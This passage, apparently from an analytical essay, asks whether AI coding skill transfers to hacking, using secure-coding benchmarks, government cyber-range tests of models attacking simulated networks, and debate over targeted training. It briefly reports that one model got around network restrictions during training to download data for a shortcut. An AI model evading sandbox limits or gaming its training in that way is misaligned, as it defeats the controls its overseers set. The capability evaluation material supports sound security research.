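Human experience also gives reasons to expect coding ability to help with hacking. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, compares AI systems with doctors, who can't learn to treat poisoning without learning how to poison, and with bridge engineers, who know where to place explosives. He argues that a model able to find and repair vulnerabilities must have the knowledge to attack them. The comparison is persuasive about knowledge but less so about skill, because people with the same knowledge can still be much better at the task they have practised. Many developers also never study attacks, whereas doctors study poisons as part of their job.

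The Build It, Break It, Fix It contests offer more direct evidence, since teams that had built a working program found more security flaws in other teams' programs. Familiarity with the task and general ability are two possible explanations, and both would also help an AI system. A model that can build a payment system has learned what such a system should protect, and it can use any general reasoning that helped it learn to program to attack one.

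Ptacek's account of his former profession supports the same conclusion. In 15 years of paid work, he found that most exploit development involved little new science and that the vulnerabilities with the greatest impact tended to be boring. Besides luck and occasional insight, the work took determination, incentive, basic programming and debugging skill, and knowledge of the literature. A good coding model has the programming skill and much of the knowledge, and its user can supply the goal and pay for long searches. If he is right about what the job requires, it would be surprising if a model could code very well but not hack.

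Better programming can improve security without any new security knowledge. When Patir and colleagues gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini access to files and a command line, the share of its functions that both worked and were secure rose from 60.5 to 91.6 percent. They attribute the gain to better construction of the software. With the tools, the model could more reliably apply the security principles it had already learned.

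Range restriction also makes the weak effects of experience in the human studies less informative about AI than they seem. Those studies mostly compared programmers with one another, whereas within a few years AI systems have gone from barely being able to write a working function to building and repairing large programs. An improvement that large could greatly increase an AI system's ability to hack, even if a few more years of experience make little difference among developers.

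## What AI systems show: secure coding and hacking measured

Researchers can also test AI systems directly instead of comparing them with people. To measure secure coding, they give a model a programming task and run two sets of tests on the resulting program. Functional tests check whether it does what the task required, and security tests check whether it withstands attacks. If most of a model's programs pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, the model resembles the freelancers who built a working registration page but stored the passwords in plain text.

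### Working code with vulnerabilities in it

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six leading models using 150 real vulnerabilities in code written by people. They removed the code that contained each vulnerability and had AI agents rewrite it from a description that never mentioned security. They made three tasks of different sizes from each vulnerability: writing the missing functions, writing whole files, and rebuilding a large part of the project. The agents could run their programs but could not see the tests or go online.

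The models produced working code in 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the 450 tasks, but none produced code that was both working and secure in more than 25.1 percent, the rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced working code in 89.1 percent of the tasks, and code that was also secure in 24.7 percent. Each vulnerability had three tasks, and even the best model avoided the vulnerability in all three only about 12 percent of the time.

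One task involved importing data from uploaded files in YAML, a text format for structured data. By default, the library for reading these files creates whatever kind of object a file names, which can let an attacker run code on the server. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, used the default. It wrote 33 checks of its own, fixed a problem with damaged files and passed all 14 functional tests, but it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted reader from the same library and passed all the functional and security tests.

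Wu and colleagues chose places where a vulnerability had already occurred, and for the public projects they favoured cases that were hard to fix, so these figures do not mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is insecure. The original code would have failed every security test, so the benchmark also cannot show whether models write less secure code than people do.

The gap is smaller on BaxBench, an older benchmark in which models build the server side of web applications. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports one run of 28 tasks without a security reminder, in which 26 programs worked (93 percent) and 17 both worked and were secure (61 percent), a gap of 32 points. The security tests did not all finish for five of the programs, so the 61 percent figure is somewhat uncertain. The gap appears on both benchmarks, but its size depends heavily on the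 choice of tasks.

Agents can also introduce new vulnerabilities. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that more than 20 percent of the working solutions on a benchmark called SecureAgentBench contained one that the original code did not have.

### Which vulnerabilities models avoid

Wu and colleagues grouped the vulnerabilities by the kind of defence they require. The table shows how often the six models, taken together, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack.

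| Kind of vulnerability | Working and secure |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% |
| Unsafe handling of files and paths | 24.3% |
| Injection of commands or code | 23.9% |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 19.0% |
| Missing or faulty access control | 18.3% |
| Missing checks on input | 14.6% |
| Tricking the server into fetching a forbidden address | 2.4% |
| Revealing data that should stay private | 0.7% |

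Wu and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that some defences are part of writing code well, while others require a programmer to think about how people will use and attack the finished system. A careful programmer checks that data fit into memory without being asked, but the code doesn't show which data a page should withhold or which addresses a server should refuse to contact.

Developers show a similar pattern. Most reviewers in the holiday experiment found the SQL injection but missed the negative number of days.

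Models also have a reason for writing insecure code that has no close human equivalent. Security experts audited 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the published version of a program from memory, including its vulnerability. This is a result of testing models on public code that they may have seen in training. It can't explain everything, though. The 35 Java vulnerabilities came from companies' own software, which the models had probably never seen, and the models' code was secure in only 17.8 percent of those tasks. (The Java tasks also contained more of the difficult kinds of vulnerability.)

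Existing code may lead an agent to repeat the mistakes behind the original vulnerability. Agents produced working code less often on larger tasks, but their code was no less secure. When GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt a large part of a project, the result was both working and secure nearly a third of the time, more often than when it filled in single functions. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding design, which led to the vulnerability, while an agent starting afresh chooses its own design.

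*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do before they submit their code. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller model that writes less secure code, on SusVibes, a benchmark that has agents add features to real Python projects. On tasks where both models produced working code, Qwen tended to stop once the program worked, and it was less than half as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to plan and test effectively for the security risks that the task description didn't mention.

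Taking more steps does not seem to make an agent's code more secure. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps and wrote the most secure code, while three other models took about twice as many steps and did worse. An agent can spend many steps testing normal use, as Kimi-K3 did with its 33 checks, without trying a single attack.

### What a reminder changes

Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities."

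| Model | Working, no reminder | Working, with reminder | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the reminder raised the rate of secure code by 15 to 21 points and hardly affected whether the code worked. So these models could write many of the defences they had left out, like the freelancer who replaced plain-text passwords with bcrypt in four minutes.

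The reminder multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of writing code that was both working and secure by about 2.6. The estimate from the first freelancer study was 6.6, but it was so imprecise that the effect on people may not be larger. The tasks were also very different.

Most of the models' programs failed even with the reminder. It brought the three responsive models to about 50 percent on memory errors, file handling and the loading of stored objects, but they still almost never withheld private data or refused forbidden addresses. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models lack knowledge of secure coding. The models may instead have the knowledge but not connect it with the task, as often happened with developers.

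A more specific prompt could help distinguish between these explanations. If a model writes the right defence after someone asks "which users should be able to see this record?", it had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it until prompted. If it still fails, it probably lacks that knowledge.

### Can a model find the flaws that it writes?

The most direct way to separate recognising vulnerabilities from avoiding them is to have a model write code and then review it. *Broken by Default* tested older models such as GPT-4o this way, and they recognised most of the vulnerabilities in their own programs. For newer models, the evidence comes from separate tests of each skill.

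GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote code that was both working and secure in about a quarter of the tasks set by Wu and colleagues. Irregular, a company that tests the security skills of AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the same model averaged 85 percent on challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Claude Fable 5 is another. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic called it the "same underlying model" as Mythos, with safeguards that pass requests about topics such as cybersecurity to an older model. In one Anthropic test, Mythos 5 without those safeguards found at least a memory error in 80 percent of the programs. Yet Fable 5 wrote working code without the relevant memory error in only 39 percent of the memory tasks set by Wu and colleagues, and memory errors were the kind it avoided most often.

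The percentages are not directly comparable because the programs and scoring differed. Safeguards also blocked some of Fable 5's attempts, which lowered its coding score. In the hacking tests, the models were told to look for vulnerabilities, but the coding tasks never mentioned security, so attention to security could explain part of the difference. The results do show that a model can be very good at finding vulnerabilities and still write many of them when the task does not mention security.

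A better test would return each insecure program to the model that wrote it, in a new session, and ask it to find the vulnerabilities. If GPT-5.6 Sol found 80 percent of them, most of its insecure code would come from failing to avoid flaws it could recognise. If it found only 20 percent, it would be failing to recognise most of them both when writing and when reviewing, and a different model might make a better reviewer. There is some reason to expect models to differ, since at least one of the six wrote secure code in 44 percent of the tasks, but no single model did so in more than 25.1 percent.

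### How well models hack

Governments and companies test hacking skills in two main ways. Capture-the-flag contests test particular skills in isolation. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a whole attack, moving from one computer to the next until it reaches a goal.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the AI Security Institute in April 2026, reports that the model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level contest tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

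The network was an easy target in some respects. Nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute's ranges at the time also deliberately included kinds of weakness common in real companies, such as outdated software and reused passwords. A model could therefore succeed by recognising familiar weaknesses and combining them.

In December, the AI Security Institute reported on a harder network called Zero Energy. According to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute had reviewed the design's security and had not deliberately left a way in. This makes the test closer to real vulnerability discovery, because an agent had to find weaknesses the designers did not know about.

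OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

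Three conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice:

- The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the public versions from helping with attacks.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to what the models did.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the network was still difficult. But the institute's test had no defenders, so it did not require staying unnoticed, which is a large part of a human red team's work. This omission may matter most for judging the danger to real companies. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol from 85 to 100 percent at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but hardly at all at evading detection, where the scores were 52 and 51 percent. Irregular also reported no successful attacks on fully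 hardened targets.

### Where the hacking skill came from

These scores rule out one prediction someone might draw from the human evidence, that AI systems good at programming would remain poor at hacking. They do not show that learning to program made the systems good at hacking. A model can have both skills because one led to the other, because its developer trained it in both, or because both depend on general reasoning.

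Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not explicit training (Carlini and colleagues, April 2026). Even if this is accurate, the explanation includes no estimate of how much each of the three contributed.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts the explanation. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), he suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks through reinforcement learning, though he calls this highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

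Millidge sees the pattern of improvement as evidence that Mythos Preview was trained specifically to hack. The model improved enormously at hacking, substantially at software engineering and less in most other areas. In his experience, larger models improve broadly but modestly, while a sudden jump in one skill usually comes from training aimed at it. Hacking also suits such training because there is plenty of open-source software to attack, and checking whether an attack succeeded is much easier than inventing one. Anthropic already had the necessary infrastructure from training coding agents.

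Millidge still gives coding an important role. Reinforcement learning can strengthen successful behaviour only if the model sometimes succeeds, and he thinks coding skill made the first successes possible. On his account, coding skill produces savings, so the dispute is mainly about direct transfer.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks in its June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Most of the benchmarks measure how well models build exploits for known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues likewise described Mythos Preview's exploit development as a "step-change" in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026).

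Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in vulnerability discovery. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record at 21 organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level, and in May it was 262 percent above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools.

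A jump concentrated in exploitation fits Millidge's theory fairly well, since coding tasks give little practice in exploitation. It doesn't prove the theory, because the jump could also come from a larger model crossing a threshold at which it can carry out long, exact sequences of steps.

Mythos Preview may also have had some unintended practice at breaking out of restricted systems during training. Anthropic reported that in about 0.01 percent of training episodes, the model got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. If the training included 100 million episodes, that would have happened about 10,000 times, although repeating a few tricks many times would have taught the model little.

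### Two models without targeted training

Anthropic's later models provide better evidence on direct transfer. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it avoided training either Opus 5 or its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cybersecurity tasks. Opus 5 is substantially better at programming than Opus 4.8. If coding and other general skills do not transfer to hacking, the two models should have similar hacking scores.

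The system card for Opus 5 compares the model with Mythos 5 on tests of hacking skill. In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model searches open-source programs for memory errors without hints and tries to build an exploit. The Firefox test starts with known crashes in the web browser. ExploitBench starts with known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attacks.

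| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: programs with at least one memory error found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the share of programs in which the model found a memory error doubled, and working exploits for Firefox rose sixfold. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, a model's hacking skill, including exploitation, can improve greatly without targeted training. This weakens Millidge's main reason for suspecting such training in Mythos Preview, though it can't show what that model's training contained.

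The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of coding skill. Opus 5 also improved at reasoning, using computers and checking its own work. Its training text runs to May 2026, so it could include newer writing about vulnerabilities. Anthropic also trained it partly on text produced by other models, which might have passed on some of their security skill even if nobody chose the text for that purpose.

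Opus 5 is still worse than Mythos 5 at building exploits, but the two are closer in network attacks. An early version of Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts when the AI Security Institute tested it. The institute judged that version about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, poorly secured networks. Any need for separate practice may therefore be limited to the most technical part of hacking.

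### The experiment that would isolate transfer

To find out what coding contributes, researchers would have to train comparable models that differ only in their coding training and their exposure to security material. The simplest design has four models of the same size. Two get a lot of coding training and two get little, and only one model in each pair is trained on writing about security. The researchers would then test all four on finding vulnerabilities in unfamiliar programs.

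Suppose the models find these numbers of vulnerabilities out of 100:

| Training text | Little coding training | Much coding training |
|---|---|---|
| Without security material | 5 | 35 |
| With security material | 15 | 70 |

Coding training would then raise the number of vulnerabilities found by 30 for models that had never read about security and by 55 for models that had. Coding skill would transfer directly to hacking, and it would help more in combination with security knowledge. If the strong coder trained without security material found only 6 vulnerabilities, coding skill would be nearly useless for hacking until a model had read about attacks.

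Both outcomes are compatible with a score of 70 in the bottom right corner. Today's most capable models all belong in that corner, because they have had extensive coding training and have read a great deal about security. We can't work out the other three numbers from these models' scores, however high they are.

Researchers could also use the same models to measure savings by giving each one targeted security training and recording how much it needed to reach a fixed standard. If the weak coder needed 10,000 practice tasks and the strong coder 2,000, coding skill would have reduced the security training needed by 80 percent. A fifth model with extra training in mathematics instead of coding would show whether programming itself helps or whether any demanding practice in reasoning does.

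The experiment would be expensive. Using small models would make it cheaper but less informative, because if none of them could find vulnerabilities, researchers could conclude little about larger ones. Removing the security material would also be difficult. The history of a public software project, for example, contains security fixes and explanations of the flaws. Deleting these would remove some good programming examples, so the filtered models might also be worse at coding.

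Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment with some of these features. They trained copies of one model, Qwen 3.5 35B, on different mixtures of examples. Two mixtures were almost the same size, at 1,670 and 1,648 examples. Both contained ordinary coding tasks and tasks in writing secure code, but the second also included 95 examples of planning for security and 110 of writing security tests. The model trained on the second mixture wrote secure code more often. A third copy, trained only on examples of finished secure work, became better at writing working programs but not reliably better at making them secure.

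Seeing correct solutions was not enough for the model to recognise when a defence was needed, just as lectures were not enough for the contest teams. Practice at asking what could go wrong seems to have helped the model, and the benefit extended to kinds of vulnerability absent from its training. With further training, the share of code that both worked and was secure against such vulnerabilities rose by 11.5 points on SusVibes and 7.1 on BaxBench.

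Security training also improved ordinary programming. Every trained copy did better than the original model on SWE-bench Verified, a general test of repairing software, by up to 4.1 points. This could be transfer from security to development, though the opposite direction is the one that matters for hacking. But the security examples were also programming tasks, so the improvement may just come from more programming practice.

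The experiment measured secure coding, not attacks, and varied only the later training of a model whose earlier training had already included material about security. With little extra work, its trained copies could be used to test whether those that learned to plan and test for security also find more vulnerabilities in other people's programs than models that code equally well but lack that training. If they did, some of what a model learns by defending its own code would carry over to attacking someone else's.
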